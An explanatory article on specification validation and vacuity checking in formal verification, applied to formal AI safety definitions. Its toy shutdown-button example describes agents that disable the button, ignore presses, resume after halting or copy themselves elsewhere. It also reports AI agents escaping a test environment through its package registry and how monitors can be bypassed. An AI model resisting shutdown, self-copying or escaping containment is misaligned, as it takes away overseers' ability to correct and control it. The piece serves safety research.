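# Checking whether a formal safety definition says what it should: specification validation from formal verification

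## How can a safety definition be wrong when its proof is right?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that hardware or software does what a precise written description, called a specification, requires. Makers of chips, aircraft electronics and communication protocols use it because a proof covers every possible run of a system, whereas a test covers only one. But the proof does not check the specification itself. If engineers write a specification that differs from what they wanted, the proof can be correct and the system still unfit for its purpose. Specification validation is the search for such errors.

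The same problem arises in AI safety. Researchers have proposed safety definitions, which are formal conditions meant to capture what people informally want from AI agents, such as accepting shutdown. A theorem about such a definition can be correct even if the definition allows agents that nobody would call safe.

### Models, specifications and proofs

A proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, rather than the physical system itself. In model checking, one of the main methods of formal verification, the model is a graph. In *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe this graph as a set of states, arrows for the possible steps between states, and labels that record which basic facts are true in each state. Every state has at least one outgoing arrow, so a system that has come to rest is modelled as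 repeating its last state forever.

The specification is a formula about how those labels may change over time. A program called a model checker searches the graph exhaustively to check whether the formula is true at the start state. If it is false, most checkers print a counterexample, a run of the system that shows the failure.

The examples that follow need only three operators from computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced in the early 1980s.

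- AG p: p is true now and at every later moment, on every path the system could take.
- AX p: p is true at every possible next step.
- EF p: on at least one path, p is true now or at some later moment.

The operators can be nested. For example, Clarke and colleagues give the formula AG EF start, which means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads back to the start. The formula doesn't require the system ever to take that path. The arrow → means "if … then", and in logic an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false.

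Checking such a formula is mechanical, so people use judgement only in drawing the graph and writing the formula. To find where EF p holds, the checker marks every state labelled p, then keeps marking states that have an arrow into the marked set until there are none left to add. This procedure always ends on a finite graph.

### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification matches what its authors intended. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual way of telling them apart, two questions from 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

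The errors are easier to locate with the finer breakdown in *No More Garbage In* (Zave and Nelson, 2023), which separates the implementation, the specification (how the system behaves at its interface with the outside), the domain knowledge (how the surroundings behave by themselves), and the requirements (how the surroundings should behave once the system is in place). A complete argument requires proving that the implementation implies the specification, that the domain knowledge and the specification together imply the requirements, and that the domain knowledge is consistent with the specification. Without the third proof, the second could succeed for any requirements, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion.

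Even with all three proofs, the domain knowledge and the requirements are still texts that somebody wrote, and no theorem compares them with the world. For this reason, Zave and Nelson hold that validation is inherently informal, although formal tools can assist it. Much of it consists of writing what they call designations, plain-language notes that tie each formal term to something real. Their example is a formal theory of baking, in which a layer cake has more than one layer. If a layer is described as any "distinct horizontal stratum within the cake", readers will disagree about whether the icing counts, so the formula's meaning is unclear even though the formula itself is unaffected.

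So no program can establish that a specification is correct. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which deals with specifications for AI-written code, says that only the user can judge a specification, because the intention exists only in the user's head. Tools have also tended to help least when a check passes, which is when help is most needed. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, observes that most model checkers give a counterexample when the answer is "no" but no further information when it is "yes", although an error in the model or the specification can produce a "yes" just as easily.

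In ordinary engineering, the people who design, code and test a system by hand are a partial safeguard against a wrong specification, because they notice when it requires something odd and quietly do the sensible thing instead. Heimdahl's *A Case for Specification Validation* calls this collateral validation. Tools that generate code directly from the specification remove those people. Heimdahl made this argument when model-based development was spreading in avionics, and it seems to apply at least as strongly when an AI system that optimises for passing the check produces the implementation.

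### Safety definitions as specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for giving AI systems the sort of assurance that engineers demand of aircraft. In this programme, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The paper includes earlier work on corrigibility among the candidates for the safety specification. A corrigible agent does not resist correction by its operators, which the paper describes as making a system safer without ensuring that it behaves safely.

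A definition of corrigibility, or of "does no harm", thus plays the same logical role as a chip's specification in hardware verification. It is a formula (or a mathematical condition that could be written as one), it refers to a model, and theorems establish which agents meet it. The role is the same even though some of these definitions come from outside this programme and many have no verifier attached.

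In formal verification, a "safety property" is a claim that some bad thing never happens, and a finite part of a run is enough to refute it. Dalrymple and colleagues state that they use "safety" in the broader sense common in AI, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and the term "safety definition" follows that usage.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list four conditions that a proof of safety depends on and cannot establish. The program that checks the proof must be sound, and the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent. The definitions must be adequate, since otherwise the proved statement may be true without capturing what people mean by safety. The link between the model and the deployed system must also be adequate, since otherwise the model may be safe while the real system is not. The first two conditions determine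 whether the proof is right, and there is practical reason to worry about them, since recent releases of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired flaws in its core, some of which AI systems had found. The third and fourth are matters for validation, and even a perfect proof does not settle them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise list specification and validation as a research area separate from verification.

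### An agent with a shutdown button

The following example is a construction for illustration, far smaller than any real system. An agent does some job, and a human has a button for shutting it down. The model has four states:

- *working*, the start: the agent does its job and the button functions;
- *pressed*: the human has just pushed the button;
- *halted*: the agent has stopped;
- *blocked*: the agent has disabled the button and carries on with its job.

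The agent has a choice in two of these states, working and pressed. When working, it can work, and then the human decides whether the next state is working or pressed. Or it can block the button, and the state is then blocked forever. When pressed, it can halt and stay halted forever, or it can ignore the press and return to working. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each history of observations. If the rule depends only on the current state, two choices in each of two states make four policies, and each policy yields its own graph for a model checker to search.

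Suppose the designers want an agent that shuts down when told to. A natural first attempt is

D1: AG(pressed → AX halted).

D1 requires that, at every moment on every path, if the button has just been pressed, the agent is halted at the next step. The agent that works and ignores the button fails D1, and the counterexample is the run working, pressed, working. The agent that works and halts meets D1, as do both agents that block the button. No path from the start in the blocking agents' graphs reaches the pressed state, so the "if" half of D1 is never true, which makes the whole formula true everywhere. One of these two agents would ignore a press if one were possible, but it still meets D1.

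Three of the four policies satisfy D1, then, two of them only because nobody can ever press the button. The designers could repair this by demanding that the button stay within reach:

D2: D1, and AG(not halted → EF pressed).

D2 requires that some path lead to a press as long as the agent has not halted. The checker tests this with the marking procedure. For the agent that works and halts, it marks pressed, then working (which has an arrow into pressed), and then finds nothing more to mark. The only reachable unmarked state is halted, which D2 exempts. For the blocking agents, no arrow leads into pressed, so the start state stays unmarked and D2 fails. The only policy left is the one the designers intended.

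That is a tempting place to stop. But D2 singled out the right agent from a list of four, and in all four a halt was permanent because the model made it so. Consider a changed agent that halts for one step and then resumes work, which replaces the loop at halted with an arrow back to working. This agent is halted at the step after every press, and a press is always possible later, so it meets D2. A third clause excludes it:

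D3: D2, and AG(halted → AX halted).

An agent could copy itself to another machine, then halt permanently when the human presses the button. The copy would keep working, but the agent would still meet D3 because the model has no term for copies and the agent's graph is the same as the intended agent's.

| Agent | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works; halts when pressed | met | met | met |
| Works; ignores the press | not met | not met | not met |
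| Blocks the button; would halt if pressed | met, trivially | not met | not met |
| Blocks the button; would ignore a press | met, trivially | not met | not met |
| Halts for one step, then resumes | met | met | not met |
| Halts for good; a copy keeps working | met | met | met |

Every entry in the table is a correct verification result.

### Vacuous definitions

A specification is vacuous in a system when it holds there for a trivial reason, so that some part of it makes no difference to the result. For example, the blocking agents would still satisfy D1 if "halted" were replaced with "working", which reverses the demand. Engineers have developed a formal test for vacuity based on this kind of replacement. Vacuity depends on the system as well as the specification. D1 is vacuous for the blocking agents but not for the agent that works and halts.

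The error also occurs in practice. Heimdahl describes a project with the avionics company Rockwell Collins and NASA's Langley Research Center. Engineers modelled the part of an aircraft's flight guidance system that selects its operating mode and wrote more than 300 CTL properties for it. Many had the same form as D1, with a predefined condition such as "when the pilot has manually selected a lateral mode" in the "if" half. If the model defined that condition so strictly that it could never be true, the proof would succeed but be meaningless.

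Optimising an AI agent may favour the trivial way of satisfying a definition. Suppose a developer searches the policies that satisfy D1 for the one that gets the most work done. A blocking agent never stops, so it does at least as much work as the obedient one, and more whenever the human presses the button. The search will therefore favour blocking. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general version of this argument with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A specification that tracks people's judgement well enough in ordinary cases may need to be far more accurate when a strong optimiser uses it as a target.

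### Definitions that are too weak

A definition is too weak when systems it was meant to exclude can meet it. D1 is too weak because of its vacuous cases. D2 is too weak even in a case that isn't vacuous, where the agent is pressed, halts, and resumes after one step. Its authors assumed that a halt would be permanent but left that requirement out of the definition. Engineers also make small deliberate changes to a system, like the one that produced this agent, and see whether the check fails. They do this to measure coverage, the share of a system's behaviour that a specification constrains.

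Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines the same problem in a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. The tool returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Levine classifies this as a gap in the definition of the desired behaviour, separate from any fault in training or testing. Careful reading does not always catch such gaps. *Intent Formalization* describes a program specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong but that an automated measure then showed to be incomplete. Changing a one-way implication to an "if and only if" corrected it.

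### Definitions that are too strong, or that nothing can meet

A definition can also exclude systems that its authors would have accepted. For example, an agent might need one step to close a valve before it stops, which adds a new state, *stopping*, between pressed and halted. Most people would call this agent well behaved, perhaps better behaved than one that freezes immediately. But it fails D1, because the state right after the press is not halted. It also fails the second clause of D2, because in the stopping state the agent has not yet halted and no further press follows.

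The flight guidance project required that pressing a certain switch select Heading Select mode if that mode was not already selected. Heimdahl calls this requirement well validated and non-controversial, but the model failed the check. The counterexamples showed two situations in which the system should ignore the switch: when a higher-priority event arrived at the same moment, and when this side of the duplicated system was on standby. Engineers had implemented both cases correctly, although no document specified them. By the end, the team had modified virtually all of its original English requirements.

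Errors of this kind are comparatively easy to notice when someone has a good system to try, because a failed check comes with a counterexample. They are harder to notice when the definition stands alone in a paper. In the extreme case, the definition is unsatisfiable, meaning that no system can meet it. Suppose D2 left out the words "not halted" and required only AG EF pressed, on the reasonable-sounding ground that the button should always remain available. None of the four policies would then pass. The obedient agent would fail because it halts forever, and nobody can press anything from the halted state. An agent outside those four, which halts for one step and then resumes, would pass, so the altered definition would reject the intended agent and accept a bad one. If the clause from D3 were also added, no system could pass, provided that "pressed" and "halted" never label the same state,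 because a press must always remain possible, every press leads to a halt, and no press is possible after a halt.

Theorems can hold for an unsatisfiable definition. If no agent meets the definition, "every agent that meets this definition is harmless" is true, and so is "every agent that meets this definition is dangerous".

### Wrongly scoped definitions

D3 fails on the copying agent for a different reason, which is that it is wrongly scoped. A definition is wrongly scoped when it is correct about the model but rests on a model or an assumption that leaves out what matters. The designers have to change the model to fix D3. Adding a fourth clause would not help, because any new clause would use the labels working, pressed, halted and blocked, and the copying agent and the intended one are identical in those terms.

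Where the fault lies depends on what "halted" designates. If it means that this one process has stopped, the model is accurate about that process, but the definition requires too little. If it means that the agent is no longer running anywhere, the definition requires the right thing, but the model is false because it includes a transition from pressed to halted that the copying agent does not actually make. The formula alone does not show which meaning was intended, so it is useful to write designations down.

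Kang and Kim discuss a recent incident with this structure, although it involved no proof. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI left an isolated test environment through its package registry, the only component with limited internet access, and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Kang and Kim argue that a monitor around a program blocks only what passes through it, so its protection depends on every way out passing through it. If the ways out are few enough to list, engineers can check this outright, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the deployed system.

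Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every such guarantee is relative to the world model, but reply that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest that the guarantee account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The calculation is sound, but it requires a value for ε, and it is hard to see how the designers of D3 could have estimated the chance of an omission they had not thought of.

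## How do engineers detect a property that holds for a trivial reason?

The standard example is the requirement that every request is eventually granted. In CTL this is written AG(request → AF grant), where AF p means that on every path p is true now or later. A system that never sends a request meets this requirement because the "if" half of the formula is never true, and would do so even if the part that issues grants were missing. Kupferman and Vardi use this example in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). Engineers call the fault antecedent failure, since the antecedent is the "if" half of an if-then statement. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Gurfinkel and Chechik trace the name to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994).

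The fault can also lie in the model of the system's environment, rather than in the formula or the design. Requests usually come from the environment, so an engineer who models it too narrowly can accidentally rule them out. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that the environment alone then makes the formula true, so the formula would be true of any system placed in that environment.

Engineers can look for antecedent failure by hand. For the formula above, they would also check EF request, which holds if some path leads to a request. But someone has to remember to write the extra check for every formula, and the check only works for formulas with an if-then form. A general method needs a definition of "trivial reason" that a program can apply to any formula.

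### When part of a formula makes no difference

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's laboratory in Haifa, published such a definition in 1997 and a fuller account in 2001. It uses subformulas, which are the parts of a formula that are themselves formulas. For example, AG(request → AX ack), which means "every request is acknowledged at the next step", contains the subformulas request, ack, AX ack and request → AX ack.

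- A subformula *affects* a formula in a model if replacing the subformula with some other formula changes whether the whole is true in that model.
- A formula is *vacuous* in a model if it has a subformula that does not affect it there.

The definition covers antecedent failure. In a system without requests, AX ack does not affect AG(request → AX ack), because the property holds whatever formula replaces AX ack.

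A program can't apply the definition directly, because there are infinitely many replacements to try. But one replacement is enough if every subformula has a polarity, meaning that strengthening it always pushes the truth of the whole formula in the same direction. We can treat a formula as the set of states in which it is true, so "false" is the empty set, "true" is the set of all states, and every other formula lies between them. With "and", "or" and the temporal operators, enlarging the set for one part can enlarge the set for the whole but never shrink it. Negation reverses the direction, and so does the left side of an arrow, since p → q means "not p, or q".

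The program counts the negations above the subformula, with the left side of an arrow counting as one. If the number is even, "false" is the strictest replacement, because it makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds after that replacement, it would hold after any other, so the subformula does not affect whether it holds. If the number is odd, "true" is the strictest replacement. Some connectives have no polarity. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two sides is true, so making one side easier to satisfy can make the result either easier or harder to satisfy.

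The program also need not test every subformula. Suppose some large subformula makes no difference. Changing a small piece inside it is just one way of replacing the large one, so the small piece makes no difference either. It follows that if anything in the formula is idle, at least one of its smallest parts is idle, and these are simply the basic labels such as request and ack. The whole procedure is then short:

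1. Check the formula in the model. If it fails, stop and print the counterexample.
2. For each occurrence of a basic label, make a copy of the formula with that occurrence replaced by "false" (even number of negations) or "true" (odd number).
3. Check each copy in the same model. If a copy holds, the formula is vacuous and the replaced label is idle. If every copy fails, the formula is not vacuous.

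Checking a formula with k occurrences of labels therefore takes at most k extra runs of the model checker, on formulas no longer than the original. The total work grows at worst with the square of the formula's length. This is seldom a problem, because formulas tend to be short and most of the work comes from the size of the model.

AG(request → AX ack) has two labels, request and ack. Since ack is not under a negation, it becomes "false", and the copy is AG(request → AX false). Every state has a next state, so AX false is never true, and the copy is equivalent to AG(not request), meaning no request ever occurs. Since request is on the left of an arrow, it becomes "true", and the copy is equivalent to AG AX ack, meaning an acknowledgement occurs at every step after the first. The table below checks both copies on three small systems, made up for illustration, that all pass the original formula.

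| System | ack replaced by "false" | request replaced by "true" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests occur; an acknowledgement follows each one and occurs at no other time | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| Requests never occur; neither do acknowledgements | holds | fails | vacuous: ack is idle |
| Requests occur; the acknowledgement signal is stuck on | fails | holds | vacuous: request is idle |

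The system with the stuck signal does not have antecedent failure, since requests do occur in it, but it is just as broken. For the healthy system, the failure of the first copy is useful because the counterexample is a run that contains a request, which an engineer can read to see how the formula applies. On D1, the first attempt at a shutdown condition, the same replacement gives AG(pressed → AX false), which holds for both agents that block the button and fails for the one that works and halts.

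### The experience at IBM

Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 per cent of formulas held trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that this always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. Engineers also inspected example runs for the formulas that held non-trivially, and found problems for about 10 per cent of those formulas.

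If both figures are right, more than a quarter of the formulas that passed at first were faulty or passed in a faulty model. However, the word "typically" suggests a summary of experience rather than a count over a defined set of designs. The figures also apply to first runs, when models are least refined, so they don't show how many faulty formulas remained when the chip was made.

The IBM tool checked much less than the definition covers. To keep the check fast, Beer and colleagues restricted it to formulas in which one smallest "interesting" part can be singled out, and the tool replaced only that part. In AG(request → AX ack), that part is ack. The tool would therefore have caught the system without requests but missed the stuck acknowledgement signal, which shows up only when request is replaced.

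Kupferman and Vardi removed both restrictions. Their method works for CTL*, a richer logic that contains CTL, and it checks whether each subformula affects the result. That raised a theoretical difficulty with labels that occur more than once, and a practical question: whether the additional findings are worth an engineer's time.

### Labels that occur more than once

Suppose a specification requires that, at every moment, either the system is not busy and there is an acknowledgement, or the system is busy and there is an acknowledgement. This is equivalent to requiring an acknowledgement at every moment, so busy has no effect. But if the system is sometimes busy and sometimes not, the procedure above doesn't detect this. Replacing one occurrence of busy removes one of the two alternatives, and the formula then fails at the moments that alternative covered. To detect that busy has no effect,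 the program has to replace both occurrences together.

The argument from polarity fails when both occurrences of busy are replaced together, because only one of them is under a negation. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example AX p ∨ AX not p, which means that p holds in all possible next states or in none of them. This formula holds whether "true" or "false" replaces both occurrences of p. Yet p may well matter, since replacing it with a label that is on in some next states and off in others would make the formula false. Testing the two constants is therefore no longer enough to determine whether p matters.

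Under the literal definition, which allows every formula as a replacement, the result can depend on labels that have nothing to do with the property. For example, AG(p → AX p) means "once p is true it stays true". In a system that stays in a single state forever with p true, every formula is either always true or always false, so the property holds whatever replaces p and counts as vacuous. If the system also has a clock signal that alternates between on and off and has no influence on p, then p can be replaced with "the clock is on". The result, "if the clock is on, it is on at the next step", is false, so the property is no longer vacuous, although p has not changed.

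In 2003, a group led by Roy Armoni proposed replacing every occurrence of the subformula with a new symbol x and requiring the formula to hold however x is switched on and off over time. The result then doesn't depend on which labels the model has, because x can follow any pattern. Gurfinkel and Chechik show that this works for logics that describe one run at a time but fails for logics such as CTL, which also describe branching. Their definition lets x vary over every model whose behaviour matches the original step for step. It agrees with the IBM definition whenever the subformula occurs only once. In general the check can take exponential time for CTL, but for a passing formula that uses only "on every path" operators it reduces to ordinary model checking.

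Replacing all occurrences of a term together can miss a redundancy that replacing just one would reveal. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, gives the formula "grant, or else up until grant", which is true if there is a grant now, or if up stays true until a grant comes. The opening "grant, or else" is superfluous, because "up until grant" is already true when there is a grant now. A program can detect this by replacing only the first "grant" with "false", which leaves the formula's meaning unchanged. Replacing both also changes the meaning of "up until grant", so the program misses the redundancy. Fisman and colleagues conclude that no single definition of vacuity is best and that designers should choose one to suit their purpose.

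### How fine should the check be?

The main evidence for testing every label comes from *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, a 2002 study by Purandare and Somenzi that used the model checker VIS. One case is a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles per operation. Most of its formulas require some result to hold three steps after some condition holds. The IBM method replaces the result with "false", and the altered formula fails because the condition does occur, so the method reports no problem.

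Purandare and Somenzi then replaced every label in turn. One formula required, in effect, that if an operation starts and both inputs are valid numbers, the output is valid. Written out in individual signals, it had 24 labels, and 20 of the altered formulas still held. Examining these formulas, they found that the model of the environment never assigned a value to the multiplier's start input, and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so they could remove the "if" half to make the formula stronger.

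The check exposed no error in a circuit that averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream, but it showed that the top bits of two registers were enough to identify the reset state. The engineers could use this to tighten the specification.

In total, they checked 588 formulas on 88 models, and 470 formulas passed. Of those, 100, or about one in five, had at least one idle label. The older IBM method applied to only 411 of the 588 formulas and found 34 vacuous ones. Comparing 100 with 34 overstates how much the finer replacements contributed, because part of the gain came from formulas that the IBM method could not handle.

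In most cases, the more thorough check took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally less. Purandare and Somenzi evaluated the original formula and all its altered copies in a single pass, working up from the labels. At each level, the set of states for an altered copy is a lower or upper bound on the set for the original, so work done on one shortens the work on the other.

Checks for trivial passes can also take up engineers' attention with reports that are correct but useless. Purandare and Somenzi call this noise and give an example from the dining philosophers, a textbook puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share chopsticks. A formula states that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick by listing the states "right chopstick" and "both chopsticks". If the model stores each philosopher's state as two bits, one per chopstick, a check of every label reports that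 the formula could refer to one bit directly. The report is useless because the two versions mean the same thing. Such reports can also be numerous. In a model listed as "philo", a single passing formula accounted for 40 of the 547 altered copies that held across the experiment.

Purandare and Somenzi consider this overhead reasonable, and say that most of the vacuous passes led to better verification. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) object in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, while published studies report that engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest. They propose checking only for temporal antecedent failure, their extension of antecedent failure from simple if-then statements to temporal formulas. In their experience, such a failure always indicates a problem in the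 model, the environment or the property, and checking for it adds negligible running time.

The apparent conflict with the IBM report, in which every trivially true formula also pointed to a real problem, may come from how IBM tested. Its tool was used on new designs and checked only the most important part of each formula, much like the narrow check that Ben-David and colleagues recommend. The two sides also count different things as a success. Purandare and Somenzi consider a formula that an engineer can tighten a gain even if the design is correct, and they do not count how many of their 100 vacuous formulas concealed an actual fault. Without that number, the case for the fine check rests largely on one good example, the multiplier, in which the coarse check had missed two faults.

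Researchers disagree less about whether to check for vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) say that a vacuity check should accompany every run of a model checker, and that it is essential when the run produces neither a counterexample nor an example to inspect.

### Specifications that are vacuous in every system

All of these checks need a system, but in some kinds of design engineers write the specification first, then build the system from it or have a program generate it (synthesis). A definition of safe behaviour in a research paper usually has no system to check yet either. Fisman and colleagues developed a test for this setting that uses only the specification.

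The formulas are written in linear temporal logic and describe single runs of a system. G p means that p is true now and at every later step, F p that p is true now or later, X p that p is true at the next step, and p U q that q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then. A formula can be called vacuous in itself in two natural senses. In the first, some subformula can be replaced by a freely varying symbol x without changing what the formula means. In the second, the formula is vacuous in every system that satisfies it.

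Fisman and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, although the second looks easier to satisfy because it allows a different subformula to be idle in each system. If no subformula is idle in every system that meets the formula, then each subformula matters in at least one such system. These systems can be combined into one large system that may start in any of them. The large system meets the formula because each of its parts does, and every subformula matters in it because each matters in at least one part. The formula is therefore not vacuous in the large system, so the second condition fails too. Fisman and colleagues call a formula that meets either condition inherently vacuous.

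Checking for properties that hold trivially can catch simple mistakes. A beginner who wants to say "if the error signal comes on, it stays on forever" might write G(error → (error U error)). But "error until error" is true whenever error is true, so the formula reduces to "if error, then error", which every system satisfies. The correct formula is G(error → G error).

A misplaced negation can instead make a property too strict. A writer might want to say that if no grant comes one step after a request, none may come two steps after it either, and write G ¬(request → X(¬grant → X grant)). Because the negation covers the whole implication, the formula requires a request at every moment and forbids any grant after the first step. Few systems would meet it, so it is not trivially true. It is still inherently vacuous, because the last "grant" can be replaced by "false" without changing the formula's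 meaning, and a check for this would alert the writer.

In larger specifications, this often happens because several people wrote separate parts. One person writes that in mode A a certain event always eventually follows, another writes the same for mode B, and a third writes that the system is always in mode A or mode B. Together, the three statements mean only that the system is always in one of the two modes and that the event keeps recurring regardless of mode. Fisman and colleagues also cite an experiment on a real hardware block with a specification of 50 formulas. In one set of 17 formulas, 9 were redundant, meaning the others already implied them.

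This kind of redundancy isn't necessarily a mistake. The designers may want to keep the modes separate because they expect to add different details to each later. But it is useful for them to know that the distinction currently has no effect.

The result can also depend on whether the system or its environment controls a signal. Suppose a specification requires that either every busy moment is eventually followed by a grant while the system is not busy, or grants recur forever. If the environment controls busy, no system can force it to turn off, so no system can guarantee the first alternative, and the specification amounts to the second alone. If the system controls busy, it can satisfy the specification through either alternative.

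Fisman and colleagues add a version for synthesis. It looks for subformulas that could be made stricter while leaving a specification that some system could still meet. For example, a specification might require every request to be followed eventually by a grant of type 1 or type 2. A system could meet it without ever issuing a type 2 grant. Seeing this, the designer may realise that the specification should have required both.

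The worst-case complexity of testing a formula for inherent vacuity is no higher than that of testing whether any system can meet it. One exception is the search for stricter versions when the system has no outside inputs and the program replaces all occurrences of a subformula together. But the test only finds formulas that are vacuous for every system that meets them. D1 would pass the test because it is not vacuous for the agent that works and halts.

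### Checks in program verifiers

Some tools that verify programs have similar checks. One is Certora's tool for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. The engineer writes a rule, a short script in which "require" lines state assumptions, calls run the contract, and "assert" lines state what must then be true. The tool searches for an execution that satisfies every assumption and violates an assertion. If the assumptions contradict each other, no such execution exists, so the rule passes whatever the contract does.

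Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a vacuity check that ignores the engineer's assertions and tests whether any execution reaches the end of the rule. This amounts to writing "assert false" on the last line and trying to prove it. The proof should fail. If it succeeds, no execution reaches that line, and the real assertions were never tested. Replacing ack with "false" in AG(request → AX ack) uses the same technique.

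The simplest rule that a vacuity check catches assumes that a number is both greater than 2 and less than 1. A less obvious one makes a deposit, then a transfer to someone with an empty account, and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. The rule uses the same description of the caller's circumstances, including the amount of money sent, for both calls. The deposit aborts if that amount is zero and the transfer aborts if it is anything else, so no execution reaches the assertion, even though each line of the rule looks sensible.

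Certora also offers finer checks, which correspond closely to replacing individual subformulas. One takes an assertion of the form "if p then q" and reports whether p is always false, p is always true, or q is always true. For example, "if x is below 5 then x is at least 0" passes when x is an unsigned integer, because unsigned integers cannot be negative, whether or not they are below 5. The writer may have meant to declare x as signed. Other checks look for assertions that are true under any assumptions, and for assumptions that add nothing to earlier ones.

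The tool's basic mode runs the vacuity check and a test for invariants (statements meant to hold in every reachable state) that also hold in unreachable states. The remaining checks are in an advanced mode. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced one can flag correct rules. Ben-David and colleagues reached much the same compromise for hardware.

### What vacuity checks miss

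A vacuity check is easy to satisfy. AG(request → AX ack) is not vacuous in ack if the model contains even one reachable request. If a modelling error suppresses all requests except one at start-up, the formula passes and the copy with "false" in place of ack fails, so the engineer gets no warning.

Replacing subformulas also leaves the operators unchanged, so it can miss an operator that is too weak. Purandare and Somenzi give the example of AG(p → EF q), which requires that q always be reachable after p. The designer may have needed AG(p → AF q), which requires that q actually happen on every path after p. In a model that satisfies the stronger formula, the weaker one can pass with every label active. Purandare and Somenzi suggest swapping operators as well as labels, and trying weaker formulas when one fails. For instance, if AF q fails, checking EF q shows whether q is unreachable or merely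 avoidable.

A formula can be wrong even when every part of it affects the result. Suppose a communication standard requires an acknowledgement two steps after a request, but engineers misread it and use one step in both the formula and the design. The wrong formula then holds in the design and has no idle labels. Altering a formula also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the permanence of the halt, which D1 leaves out.

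Finally, the check examines only the model. If the model includes requests that the real environment never sends, AG(request → AX ack) passes in the model with every part of the formula affecting the result, but the deployed system satisfies it only because no request ever comes.

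## How do example runs and sanity properties show what a specification means?

A formula can pass a vacuity check and still require the wrong thing. To find such an error, engineers have to compare the formula with what they wanted, which is usually easier to do by looking at a concrete run. When the system fails a check against the formula, the model checker prints a run that violates it. Donaldson (2026) notes that such a run indicates a bug in either the system or the specification. When the system passes, engineers have to get an example run another way.

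### Example runs for formulas that pass

The formula AG(p → AX(q → AX r)) could describe a secure door, where p means that somebody has just presented a valid card, q that somebody has just typed the right code, and r that the door is open. If the code comes one step after the card, the door must be open at the next step.

The formula is a claim about every path, so no single run can prove it; only the whole graph can. Negating the formula doesn't produce a simpler example, because a counterexample to the negation must prove the original, which again takes the whole graph. A tool could instead print one run on which the formula holds, but every run of the system qualifies, including one in which nobody comes near the door.

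The IBM group that defined vacuity produced example runs from the altered formulas in the vacuity test. Replacing r with "false" in AG(p → AX(q → AX r)) gives AG(p → AX(q → AX false)). Since AX false is never true, the altered formula means that q never comes directly after p. This formula fails in a healthy system, and the checker prints a run that reaches p and then q. The original formula holds in the same system, so the next state must satisfy r. Extending the run by one step gives p, q, r (card, code, open door).

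Replacing either of the other two labels with "true" gives an equally useful run. When q is replaced, the altered formula requires the door to open two steps after every card, and the counterexample is a card, a wrong code and a closed door. When p is replaced, the counterexample is the right code without a card, followed by a closed door. If the system can go through all three episodes in turn, one long run contains them all, and every part of the formula matters somewhere on it. Engineers call such a run an interesting witness. Finding it takes little extra computation, because the vacuity check has to find these counterexamples anyway.

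An engineer reading the first run might notice that the code comes exactly one step after the card. If someone pauses before typing, the formula no longer requires the door to open. Whether that matters depends on how long a step lasts, which the formula does not specify.

### Reading what a specification allows

Producing a witness requires a system that passes the check, but users of Alloy, a language for describing designs as sets and relations, can start with only a description. Alloy's tool searches for examples that satisfy the description, up to a size the user sets, and draws them. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) calls an example a "bad instance" if it satisfies the specification as written but not the one the user meant to write. A bad instance shows that the specification needs to change, and often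 suggests a property to check from then on.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) gives an example about university courses, in which a person may be a student, a professor, both or neither. The requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. A first attempt at the specification reads "every student is enrolled in some course". The paper tests it on two examples written by GPT-5: a student enrolled in a course, which the specification should allow, and a professor who is not a student but is enrolled in two courses, which it should forbid. The first attempt allows both. Reversing the implication to "everyone enrolled in a course is a student" gives the right result for each example.

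"No professor is enrolled in any course" also gives the right result on both examples. This was the most common wrong answer among Cunha and Macedo's students, some of whom assumed that a professor could not also be a student. Two more examples would show that it is wrong. It is too strong because it forbids the enrolment of someone who is both a professor and a student, and too weak because it allows the enrolment of someone who is neither. Over several years, students submitted 161 different wrong formulas for this requirement, and an average of 137 for each of the 15 requirements in the exercise.

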